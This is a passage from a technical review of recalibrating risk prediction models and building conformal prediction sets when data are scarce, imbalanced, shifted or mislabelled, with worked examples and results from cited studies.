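**The intercept.** For a rare outcome, the standard error of the intercept a is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 10 events it is 0.32, so chance can easily lead the adjustment to cut everyone's predicted odds almost in half or nearly double them. Adjusting the intercept reduces the average squared error in the log-odds only if the sample has more than about 1/δ² events, where δ is the model's true intercept error. Correcting an error of 0.2 therefore takes more than about 25 events, but a handful is enough for an error of 0.77, as in the model that doubled every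 risk.

A common shortcut calculates the adjustment from the average predicted risk and the observed risk. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) describes a model that predicted an average 57.7% risk of pain after surgery, while 36.1% of patients had pain. Dividing the observed odds by the predicted odds gives 0.414, and multiplying every patient's odds by this ratio greatly improved calibration. But the new average matches the observed risk exactly only if all patients have the same predicted risk. If half the patients had predicted risks of 37.7% and half 77.7%, the new average would be 39.5% instead of 36.1%. Fitting the intercept by logistic regression avoids this error.

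Platt scaling estimates the same slope as a validation study, so it needs a similar amount of data. In the COVID-19 example, 408 events gave an interval 0.3 wide. With a tenth as many events, the interval would be about 0.95 wide, and Platt scaling could estimate a slope of 0.5 or 1.5 for a model whose true slope is 1. Models built from small samples are the most likely to need a new slope. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a new intercept is typically not enough for these models, because they are probably overfitted.

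**Temperature scaling.** Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so it can't move a prediction across 50%. It therefore can't correct the balanced marker model, which gives carriers a risk of 86% instead of 11%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a small language model's stated confidence in its answers. The ECE was 0.687 before recalibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling also failed on models trained with class weights in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of customers leaving a telephone company. The study attributes this to the predictions' two-peaked distribution, but class weights also shift the intercept, and temperature scaling has no intercept term to correct that shift.

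When a network has ordinary overconfidence and needs only a new slope, adjusting one number, the temperature T, is often enough. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) chose T so that average confidence equalled accuracy, and the results were almost the same as with standard temperature scaling. They used at least 5,000 validation images in these tests, and say it is less clear which method is best with few. One option for small samples is to blend temperature scaling with other simple corrections. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, describes this as a way to limit overfitting.

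**Isotonic regression.** Suppose two of 100 patients are sick, and they have the 60th and 95th lowest predicted risks. Isotonic regression assigns a risk of 0% to the first 59 patients, 1/35 (2.9%) to the next 35, and 1/6 (17%) to the last six. If the patient with the highest prediction had been sick, that patient would have received 100%. Isotonic regression also creates ties, which leave fewer possible thresholds for abstention. In the study of small language models, it reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

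Isotonic regression's flexibility can help when there is enough data. It was the best method for four of the five models in the telephone study. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling may need less data if its assumed curve is right but is biased if the curve is wrong. Isotonic regression assumes less but tends to overfit small samples, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) also warns.

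Refitting the whole model takes still more data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that repeated refitting never performed better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to do as well. Van Calster and colleagues describe a case where the sample was large enough. In 4,888 Austrian patients, 44% of whom had coronary artery disease, a model of the disease had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Re-estimating the model's coefficients improved its calibration.

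The hospital needs to test any recalibration method on patients whose data were not used to fit it. For example, Platt scaling on the log-odds always gives a calibration intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1 in the recalibration sample, even if it corrects predictions poorly for other patients.

### Wrong prevalence and wrong labels

Recalibration fits a model's predicted risks to a sample, so any fault in that sample passes into the risks. Suppose a hospital recalibrates the correct marker model on patients from a specialist clinic, where 10% have the disease, compared with 2% in the population. If the difference is a prevalence shift, the new intercept multiplies everyone's odds by 5.4, and carriers' risk rises from 11% to 40%. If it is an input shift, recalibration leaves the risks unchanged apart from random error.

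Wrong labels do similar damage. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) tested temperature scaling on X-rays, skin images and tissue slides after randomly changing 20% of the validation labels to another class. Temperature scaling made calibration worse in eight of nine combinations of dataset and network. For one network trained on skin images, the calibration error was 3.5 points before recalibration, 2.0 after it with clean labels and 18.8 after it with noisy labels.

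This happens because wrong labels make a network look less accurate than it is. For k classes, true accuracy A and a share ε of wrong labels, the earlier formula for random noise gives an apparent accuracy of

Ã = (1 − ε)A + (1 − A) × ε/(k − 1).

A network that is 90% accurate on seven classes appears 72% accurate when ε is 20%. If its average confidence is 90%, it looks overconfident, so temperature scaling raises T. Penso found that T grew in proportion to the noise.

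Penso's method solves the equation for A in each bin, then chooses T to match the corrected accuracies. This requires knowing the average effect of the noise, but not which labels are wrong. With a known error rate of 20%, the same network's calibration error was 3.0 points. The results became more stable as the validation set grew.

The correction is less reliable when the error rates are unknown. Penso estimated them while training the networks on labels with the same noise. The estimates were poor on the original X-ray dataset, where more than 60% of images belong to one class. With 5% of labels wrong, the calibration error was 12.8 points with the estimated rates, 5.9 when the noise was ignored and 4.3 with the true rates. Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the rates when classes are imbalanced.

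A small, carefully labelled sample can therefore be more useful than a large, carelessly labelled one. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, recalibrating the marker model on unlimited records would still leave an intercept error of about 0.4. A correctly labelled random sample with six events gives an intercept with a standard error of about the same size. At a prevalence of 2%, finding six events requires checking the diagnoses of roughly 300 randomly chosen people, on average.

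## Prediction sets built from few or unrepresentative examples

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to build a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen average frequency, such as 90%. For a tissue slide, the set might be "normal or connective tissue" instead of a single label. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true answer. Unlike recalibration, conformal prediction does not try to correct the probabilities, but both methods need a separate labelled sample, and any faults in that sample carry over to the prediction sets.

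### How split conformal prediction works

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part. The procedure for a classifier, as Boman (2026) describes it in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, has these steps:

1. Train a model on the training part.
2. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a case badly. A common choice is 1 minus the label's predicted probability.
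3. Calculate the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and use the kth smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new case, put every label whose score is no higher than the threshold into the prediction set.

If the threshold is 0.75, the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 25%. For a slide with probabilities of 60% for normal tissue, 30% for connective tissue and 10% for a tumour, the set would contain normal tissue and connective tissue. When a model predicts a number, such as blood pressure, the score can be the absolute error. The set is then an interval, the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

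The method guarantees that

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

If the cases are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 18 and the probability is 18/20. The proof doesn't require an accurate model or correct probabilities, though a poor model produces larger sets.

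The probability in this guarantee is an average over new cases and over all the calibration samples a researcher might have drawn. Coverage can therefore be lower for patients with a rare disease, and for everyone if the calibration sample is unlucky.

### What one small calibration set delivers

Once a hospital has drawn its calibration sample, the threshold is fixed and has a definite coverage in the population. If the cases are independent draws and the scores are continuous, this coverage varies from one calibration sample to another according to a known distribution,

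coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

To see why, we can replace each calibration score with its percentile in the population. The percentiles of random draws are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the kth smallest of n of these percentiles, which has this beta distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage in the proof above. The table shows how much coverage varies at a 90% target.

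| Calibration cases | k | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% | 8% |
| 30 | 28 | 5.2 points | 15% | 4% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 6% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve covers less than 80% of the population.

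Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee can therefore give doctors a false sense of safety when the calibration set is small. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but only on average over repeated calibrations with fresh cases. In practice, a hospital calibrates once and uses the same threshold for many patients. They tested this with a classifier for nine types of tissue in images of the colon. With 10 calibration images, average coverage was above the 90% target, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% predicted by the beta distribution. With 200 images, such shortfalls practically disappeared.

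A hospital can check its coverage on more labelled patients, but Boman points out that the check adds its own random error. With 99 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, and each sample contributes half of the variance.

### A guarantee for a single calibration set

Because the distribution of coverage is known, an analyst can choose a stricter threshold that makes low coverage unlikely. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose the guarantee

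P(coverage ≥ C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses both the minimum coverage C and the confidence 1 − δ. Their method finds the smallest k for which the beta distribution satisfies this. They work on fast approximations to slow engineering simulations, where the error may differ between parts of an aircraft and each part has few calibration cases.

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard method uses the 91st smallest score. About 46% of calibration sets then give coverage below 90%, and about 10% give coverage below 86%. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the analyst must use the 96th smallest score. This raises average coverage to about 95% and makes the prediction sets larger. If prediction errors are normally distributed, the intervals are about 19% wider than the standard ones with 100 calibration cases, and about 5% wider with 1,000.

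With fewer than 29 cases, no finite threshold gives 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, so the only valid set contains every possible answer. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest accepting lower minimum coverage or lower confidence when the sets are too large to be useful. With 100 cases, setting the threshold at the 92nd smallest score gives 95% confidence of at least 85% coverage, and this threshold is hardly higher than the standard method's.

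### Rare classes

Suppose a hospital applies conformal prediction to the correct marker model, with a 90% target and a very large calibration sample. Healthy people without the marker make up 89.1% of the population, and their true label has a score of 0.01. Healthy carriers make up another 8.9%, and their true label has a score of 0.11. Because the first group falls just short of 90%, the threshold is 0.11, and everyone's prediction set is "healthy". Coverage is 98% overall, which easily meets the guarantee, but it is zero among the sick, so the sets are useless for finding the disease.

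Class-wise conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each label from the calibration cases with that label. It guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α within every class. But the threshold for a class is finite only if the class has at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, which is 9 at a 90% target and 19 at 95%. With fewer, the label goes into every prediction set. A random sample from the invented population needs about 450 people, on average, to include 9 who are sick. Even then, the threshold is the highest of nine scores and has a 13% chance of covering less than 80% of sick people.

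The shortage is worst in classification tasks with thousands of classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied the photograph collections Pl@ntNet-300K, which covers 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018, which covers 8,142 species. Most of the photographs show common species, and 105 of the species in Pl@ntNet-300K had no calibration images. Ding and colleagues propose two compromises between the standard and class-wise methods.

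**Adjusting for prevalence.** The first method divides a label's predicted probability by the label's frequency in the training data and includes the labels with the highest ratios. A species that makes up 0.01% of the photographs and gets a predicted probability of 1% has a ratio of 100, while one that makes up 10% and gets a probability of 20% has a ratio of 2. If the probabilities and frequencies are exact, no other method with sets of the same average size has higher coverage averaged over species. The standard procedure sets the threshold, so the guarantee on overall coverage still holds, but individual species have no guarantee.

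**Interpolating thresholds.** The second method uses a weighted average of the class-wise and standard thresholds,

threshold for class y = τ × class-wise threshold + (1 − τ) × standard threshold,

where τ is between 0 and 1, and an infinite class-wise threshold counts as 1, the highest possible score. The proven overall coverage is only 1 − 2α, or 80% at a 90% target, but it was at least 90% in these experiments.

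For the invented disease, adjusting for prevalence would give these results.

| Method | Carriers' set | Everyone else's set | Coverage of the sick | Coverage of the healthy | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | healthy | healthy | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Class-wise | sick | healthy or sick | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Prevalence-adjusted | sick | healthy | 55% | 91% | 90% |

Two of the methods give carriers the set "sick", although 89% of carriers are healthy, so a doctor shouldn't read that set as a diagnosis. For the sick class, class-wise coverage is the share of sick people whose set includes "sick", not the share of people with the set "sick" who are sick.

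The next table shows the results for the photographs at a 90% target. A species is poorly covered if the prediction set included its name for at most half of its test images. The last row uses the largest value of τ below 1 that the researchers tabulated.

| Method | Pl@ntNet: poorly covered species | Pl@ntNet: average coverage per species | Pl@ntNet: average set size | iNaturalist: poorly covered species | iNaturalist: average coverage per species | iNaturalist: average set size |
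|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.9% | 52.5% | 1.6 | 5.8% | 84.9% | 10.9 |
| Class-wise | 0% | 97.6% | 780 | 0% | 99.2% | 7,430 |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 16.7% | 75.5% | 2.6 | 4.2% | 87.5% | 11.3 |
| Interpolated | 9.8% | 85.6% | 7.6 | 1.0% | 94.7% | 55.8 |

With the standard method, overall coverage in Pl@ntNet-300K was 90.7%, but 421 species were poorly covered. The class-wise method covered them, but every set it produced listed most of the species in the collection, too many for any user to check. Adjusting for prevalence reduced the number of poorly covered species to 180 and added only one name to the average set. The gains were smaller in iNaturalist, where the standard sets were already larger and missed fewer rare species.

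The counts of poorly covered species are rough, because 69% of the species in Pl@ntNet-300K and 90% of those in iNaturalist had fewer than 10 test images. A species with two test images and a true coverage of 90% has a 19% chance of counting as poorly covered. Ding and colleagues found similar average results in smaller versions of the datasets with 100 test images per species.

Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, change only the scores of common classes, penalising a class when the classifier ranks it low for a given image. This excludes some common labels, so the overall threshold must rise to keep the same coverage, which admits more rare labels. In one test with 1,000 classes, the coverage gap between common and rare classes fell from 2.2 to 1.1 points, and the sets became slightly smaller. A variant that targets individual classes reduced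 the average gap per class only from 19.0% to 15.9%. The test data had fewer than nine images per class on average, so part of the remaining gap is probably noise.

### Classes with no calibration data

A class without any calibration cases gives the class-wise method nothing to work with. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, propose predicting its threshold from the classifier itself. The last layer of a neural network holds a list of weights for each class, and classes with similar weights are easy to confuse. Their method has three steps:

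1. For classes with enough calibration cases, calculate how far the class-wise threshold lies from the standard one, and fit a regression that predicts this difference from the class's weights and, optionally, its frequency.
2. Use the regression to predict a difference for every class, and shrink the predictions towards zero.
3. Add one constant to all the thresholds to restore overall coverage.

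The researchers deleted the calibration images for 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The method raised the coverage of the worst of these classes by an average of 5.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average set size stayed the same. None of eight existing methods clearly improved this coverage. The researchers had to shrink the predicted differences, because using them at full strength did great harm.

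The method has no coverage guarantee for the classes without data, and Octadion and colleagues explain that no method could have one. It also had no effect on iNaturalist, where the shrinkage step reduced every predicted difference to zero. In Pl@ntNet-300K, it raised the worst coverage among the few species with at least 75 test images by 1.9 points. The ImageNet result may also be too favourable because the network had trained on plenty of images of the 300 classes that lacked calibration images, so their weights were reliable. The gain disappeared when the researchers distorted the weights by about as much as the weights of truly rare classes differ from those of other classes.

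They also found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, even thresholds chosen using the test labels did not measurably improve the worst class. The median species has three held-out images in Pl@ntNet-300K and two in iNaturalist, so many comparisons on these datasets may be unable to show whether a method helps the worst-covered species.

### Selection and shift

The guarantee fails under selection bias or distribution shift because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. In the earlier lending example, 11% of approved applicants with a certain income default, while 43% of the rejected ones would have defaulted. If the prediction set for this income contains only "will repay", its coverage is 89% among approved applicants and 57% among rejected ones.

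Distribution shift can also reduce coverage far below its target. Octadion and colleagues calibrated a classifier for 90% coverage on clear photographs, then tested it on photographs with much lower contrast. Coverage fell to 5.3%, and about three-quarters of the images received an empty set because no label had a high enough probability.

Class-wise thresholds keep their coverage guarantee when prevalence shifts, because new cases remain exchangeable with the calibration cases of their own class. The standard method does not. If the invented disease spread to 15% of people while the model and threshold stayed the same, the set "healthy" would cover only 85% of the population.

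For an input shift, weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case an importance weight. At a 90% target, the threshold is the lowest score q for which

(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to q) / (total weight of calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 0.9.

The denominator includes the new case's weight because that case's score is unknown and might be very high. If this weight is more than a tenth of the total, no score satisfies the condition and the set contains every label. Suppose 100 calibration cases have a total weight of 100, and a new patient belongs to a group that is 12 times as common in the target population as in the calibration data. The patient's weight is then 12 out of a total of 112, or 10.7%, so the set contains every label.

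The guarantee for weighted sets requires the same assumptions as importance weighting. One is that people with the same features have the same risk in both populations. This is false for the rejected applicants, so weighting by income wouldn't restore their coverage. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, which makes the threshold less stable. Other weighted methods handle prevalence shift, but they need the new prevalence or an estimate of it.

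Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe what happens to coverage when nobody corrects for a shift. Let B be the coverage that a threshold would have without the shift, which follows the beta distribution. If the new case is independent of the calibration sample, coverage after the shift is

F_new(F_cal⁻¹(B)),

where F_cal and F_new are the cumulative distribution functions of the scores before and after the shift. The inverse function finds the threshold that has coverage B in the calibration population, and F_new gives that threshold's coverage in the new one. The shift therefore moves the whole beta distribution, or "transports" it.

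In one example, a model's normally distributed errors become 10% larger, which lowers coverage by about 3 points from a 90% target. With 30 calibration cases, the probability that coverage is below 85% rises from 15% to about 32%. With 1,000 cases, coverage would nearly always be between 84% and 89%, so a larger calibration set makes coverage more predictable but does not bring it back to 90%.

Cases that resemble each other cause a different problem, because they provide less independent information. Ramos and colleagues consider groups of cases with identical scores, such as near-duplicate images from the same patient. If a hospital calibrates on 190 images, ten with identical scores from each of 19 patients, coverage for new patients has the same distribution as with one image per patient. Coverage then has a 20% chance of being below 85%, compared with less than 2% for 190 independent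 images.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that when some calibration labels are wrong, the guarantee applies to the recorded labels of new cases, not their true labels. Random errors usually make the sets too large, because a wrong label tends to have a low predicted probability and so a high score, which raises the threshold.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and a random label replaces the true one in 20% of calibration cases. The probability that a prediction set contains a random label is the set's size divided by 10. Even if the sets always include the true label, they must contain five labels on average to cover 90% of the recorded labels.

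Penso corrects for such errors when their rate ε is known. For any threshold,

true coverage = [recorded coverage − ε × (average set size / number of classes)] / (1 − ε).

The analyst then chooses the threshold at which the corrected coverage reaches the target. In the example, sets that average two labels and contain the true label 90% of the time contain the recorded label only 76% of the time, so the analyst should aim for 76% coverage of the recorded labels. Overestimating ε would lower this figure and could make the sets too small. The same can happen with numerical predictions. In simulations, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that noisy outcomes made the standard intervals too wide, while overestimating the noise made the corrected ones too narrow.

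Correcting the labels themselves also helps. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong labels in a calibration dataset from 4.6% to under 0.9%. The prediction sets became smaller at all four calibration sizes tested, from 500 to 9,500 cases.

A few wrong labels can make the class-wise threshold for a rare disease far too loose. If 1% of people are sick and 1% of labels are wrong, half of the people labelled "sick" in the calibration data are healthy. To cover 90% of the people labelled "sick", the prediction sets must include "sick" for at least 80% of the mislabelled healthy people, and so for about the same share of all healthy people.

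Label errors that depend on the features can have the opposite effect and lower coverage among the sick. Suppose a fifth of sick patients look healthy, and doctors record all of them as healthy. The threshold for "sick" then comes only from the other four fifths. It covers 90% of those, but if it misses all the sick patients who look healthy, true coverage among the sick is 72%.

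## When the faults occur together

Real datasets often have several of these faults at once. A hospital's records of a rare disease may contain few cases, come mostly from patients who worried a doctor, and include wrong diagnoses. Some faults multiply each other's effects, while others partly cancel out or make each other harder to detect.

### One patient and three distortions

Suppose 2% of a population has a disease, one patient has a true risk of 5%, and sick people are four times as likely as healthy people to enter the records, regardless of their other features. The odds of disease in the records are then four times the true odds for every patient. Prevalence in the records is 7.5%, and a model that learns them correctly estimates this patient's risk at 17%.

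If an analyst now balances the classes, the odds grow by another factor of 12.25 and the patient's risk becomes 72%. The two factors multiply to 49, which is also the factor for balancing a random sample from the population. The balanced model therefore gives this patient 72% with or without selection, and the selection bias can't be seen in its predictions. The bias reappears when the analyst corrects the odds.

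| Data or correction | Prevalence | Patient's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2% | 5% |
| Selected records | 7.5% | 17% |
| Selected records, then balanced | 50% | 72% |
| Balanced model corrected to the records' prevalence | 7.5% | 17% |
| Balanced model corrected to the population's prevalence | 2% | 5% |

Correcting to the prevalence in the records undoes only the balancing. The resulting 17% would look right in a test on held-out records from the same source. Recovering the 5% requires the population's prevalence, which the records do not contain. Correcting to the population's prevalence works only because the selection ratio is 4 for everyone.

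Suppose there are 2,000 such records and 1% of the labels are wrong at random. About 151 of the people are sick, and nearly all of them keep their positive label, while about 18 healthy people are wrongly labeled positive. Roughly one in nine recorded positives is therefore false. In random records from the population it would be one in three, so selection makes the label noise less harmful here. Selection would make the noise more harmful if sick people were a quarter as likely as healthy people to enter the records, because two-thirds of the recorded positives would then be false.

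The analyst has to undo the distortions in the reverse of the order in which they occurred. In this example, selection determined who entered the records, then some labels flipped, and then the analyst balanced the classes using the recorded prevalence, which the flips had raised to 8.4%. The balanced model gives the patient a risk of 71%. Undoing the balancing gives 18.0%, removing the effect of the flips gives 17.4%, and dividing the odds by 4 to correct for selection gives 5%. An analyst who corrected for selection before correcting for the flips would get 4.3%. For a patient with a true risk of 0.5%, the same mistake would produce a negative risk.

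The effects of some faults cancel out in summary measures such as the calibration slope. Random label errors push the slope above 1, as they did for the marker model, and overfitting pushes it below 1, so a model trained on a small, noisy dataset could have a slope close to 1 by accident. Adding records with the same error rate would remove only the overfitting, and the slope would rise away from 1.

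### Wrong labels compared with missing cases

In the CLIMB benchmark, Liu and colleagues also compared the effects of different faults by adding one at a time to datasets that were already imbalanced and averaging the results. For a plain decision tree, 10% label noise lowered performance about as much as making the imbalance roughly five times as severe. Replacing 30% of the feature values with the feature's average had a similar effect.

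The 10% is a share of the minority class. The researchers relabelled a tenth of the minority cases and gave the minority label to an equal number of other cases, so the class ratio stayed the same. In a dataset of 10,000 people with 200 sick, this would change only 40 labels, or 0.4% of the total. A tenth of the recorded positives would then be false, close to the one in nine in the example above.

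The experiment increased the imbalance by removing minority cases, so a fivefold increase would leave 40 of the 200 sick people. The comparison is between 200 positive labels, 20 of them false, and 40 correct ones. That is a lot of harm from so few errors, although a single decision tree can fit individual labels closely and other models might be affected less. Removing cases changes both the number of sick people and the ratio, so the experiment can't show which of the two did the harm.

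As the data got worse, most methods for imbalanced data kept about the same advantage or disadvantage relative to the plain tree. The main exceptions were two ensembles trained on oversampled data, which lost much of their performance when very few minority cases remained. Liu and colleagues left testing combinations of added faults to future work, so their results don't show whether noise does more harm as imbalance grows.

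### Rare cases that look mislabelled

A common defence against wrong labels is to train only on examples with a low loss, meaning those whose recorded label the model gives a high probability. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label.

A correctly labelled rare case can also have a high loss, because the network has not yet learned to recognise its class. Suppose that early in training a network predicts the recorded prevalence, 8.4%, for each of the 2,000 records. Every recorded positive then has a loss of 2.5 and every recorded negative a loss of 0.09. If an analyst knows that 1% of the labels are wrong and discards the 20 records with the highest loss, all 20 will be recorded positives, and about 18 of them will belong to people who really are sick.

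Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, found this failure when they tested ten methods for noisy labels on seven collections of medical images. One method, Co-teaching, trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other, and uses the known noise rate to decide how many to keep. They applied it to 7,008 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, with 20% of the labels changed to plausible alternatives. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image from two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for ordinary training.

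With half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching had an overall accuracy of 66%, compared with 55% for ordinary training. But it did worse on most of the classes, and its overall advantage came from the largest one.

To isolate the effect of imbalance, the researchers took a nearly balanced collection of tissue images in nine classes and made a version in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table gives average accuracy over the last five passes through the data. DISC selects examples by the network's confidence and relabels some of the rest. CDR keeps all the examples but restrains the parts of the network that seem to fit wrong labels.

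| Method | Nearly balanced, 20% wrong | Nearly balanced, 50% wrong | Imbalanced, 20% wrong | Imbalanced, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 56.5% | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Co-teaching | 90.5% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 71.0% |
| DISC | 88.0% | 82.1% | 88.2% | 72.0% |
| CDR | 89.3% | 59.1% | 87.1% | 60.8% |

With ordinary training, imbalance lowered accuracy by about 3 points at 20% noise and 1 point at 50%, so the two faults did not compound. With Co-teaching, it lowered accuracy by 3 points at 20% noise and 16 points at 50%. Here the faults did compound, because imbalance weakened Co-teaching's defence against noise. Some of the loss may come from sample size, since the imbalanced version had about a quarter as many training images.

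On three datasets with real labelling errors, Co-teaching and DISC were less accurate than ordinary training. In photographs of diabetic eye disease labelled by community health workers, DISC recognised almost only healthy eyes. Ma and colleagues then gave each class its own confidence threshold and made two other changes to DISC. Together, the three changes raised its accuracy on these photographs from 45% to 57%. They didn't report the effect of the thresholds alone.

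### Correcting for class frequency when labels are wrong

Label noise also makes a dataset look more balanced than it is. When labels flip at random, large classes lose many examples to small ones. Akhtar, J. and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels*, used a version of CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, in which the largest class had 101 times as many images as the smallest. Changing 20% of the labels at random reduced the ratio calculated from those labels to 13, and changing 40% reduced it to 5.7.

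The smallest class started with 49 images. At 20% noise, about 39 of them keep their label, while roughly 270 images from other classes are given it, so about seven in eight images recorded in the class don't belong to it. A method that corrects for class frequency uses the recorded counts, so it corrects too little for the true imbalance, and most of the examples it emphasises are mislabelled.

Their method, BARGE, corrects for frequency but limits the influence of any one label. Let r_c be the predicted probability of class c after adjusting for the recorded class frequencies, and let y be the recorded label. The main part of the loss is

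1/β + Σ r_c^(1+β) − [(1 + β)/β] × r_y^β,

where β depends on the number of classes and is 0.43 for ten. This loss can't exceed (1 + β)/β, or 3.3. The usual loss, −ln r_y, has no upper limit and is already 6.9 when the recorded label has a probability of 0.1%. When the network is almost certain that a label is wrong, the label also has almost no effect on this part of the training. A second part of the method draws images with the same recorded label together in the network's internal representation, giving less weight to those whose labels contradict the predictions.

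The table gives the balanced error (the error rate averaged over classes) for three datasets with an intended ratio of 100 to 1. The version of logit adjustment used here builds the class frequencies into training.

| Images | Method | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Ordinary training | 32.5% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| | Logit adjustment | 28.7% | 45.7% | 56.0% |
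| | BARGE | 26.9% | 40.5% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Ordinary training | 64.9% | 76.4% | 84.3% |
| | Logit adjustment | 61.9% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| | BARGE | 62.2% | 75.5% | 82.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | Ordinary training | 73.9% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| | Logit adjustment | 71.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% |
| | BARGE | 72.9% | 81.3% | 84.8% |

Logit adjustment beat ordinary training on all three datasets when the labels were correct, but only on CIFAR-10 when there were wrong labels. Of the eight methods, BARGE had the lowest error in all six settings with wrong labels. Its error averaged 70.0%, and logit adjustment was next best at 72.3%. These results are averages of three runs, and several differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

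BARGE performed poorly on the rarest classes. On Tiny ImageNet, it correctly classified 1.66% of the images in the rarest third of classes at 20% label noise and 0.06% at 40%, compared with 3.57% and 0.80% for logit adjustment. The rarest class has four images before noise is added. At 40% noise, two or three of them keep the right label, and on average about 43 images from other classes are mislabelled as belonging to it. BARGE assesses the labels in a class partly by comparing them with one another, which cannot help when nearly all of them are wrong.

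One fault can mask another in the calibration results. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of logit adjustment fell from 0.35 to 0.12 as noise rose from 20% to 40%, although its balanced error rose. The extra wrong labels probably made an overconfident network less confident. At 40% noise, anyone choosing a method by ECE alone would have picked the one with an ECE of 0.047, the lowest, even though its balanced error was 94%.

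Knowledge from outside the dataset can help with both faults. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a large pretrained model with a small one to decide which cases people should label. The pretrained model labelled the cases the two models were jointly confident about, and people labelled those the small model was least certain about. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 20% of the images labelled and a fifth of the labels wrong, the small model's balanced accuracy was 39%, compared with 23% when people labelled images at random. But training on the pretrained model's labels alone gave 43%, so the noisy human labels added nothing there. When the task was to sort questions by topic, the pretrained model's labels alone gave 46%, while the combination reached 89%.

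### Selective labels and a shift at the same time

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well an existing model would predict for its patients before using it. It has their features but no outcomes. The only outcomes come from another hospital, where doctors tested some patients and not others. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate the model's average loss in this situation. They call the hospital with outcomes the source and the other the target, and their central formula is

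average loss in the target = average over the source of [p_T(X)/p_S(X)] × [D/π(X)] × loss.

Here p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the shares of source and target patients with features x. D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest, and π(x) is the chance that doctors test a source patient with features x. The first factor is the usual importance weight, and the second makes each tested patient stand in for similar untested ones. The formula requires four assumptions:

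1. Among source patients with the same features, testing is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of source patient has at least some minimum chance of being tested.
4. No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

Under the first assumption, source patients with the same features have the same average loss whether or not they were tested. Under the second, the average loss for patients with given features is also the same at both hospitals. The third and fourth keep the weights finite. Researchers can use the data to partly check the third assumption, but not to test the first two.

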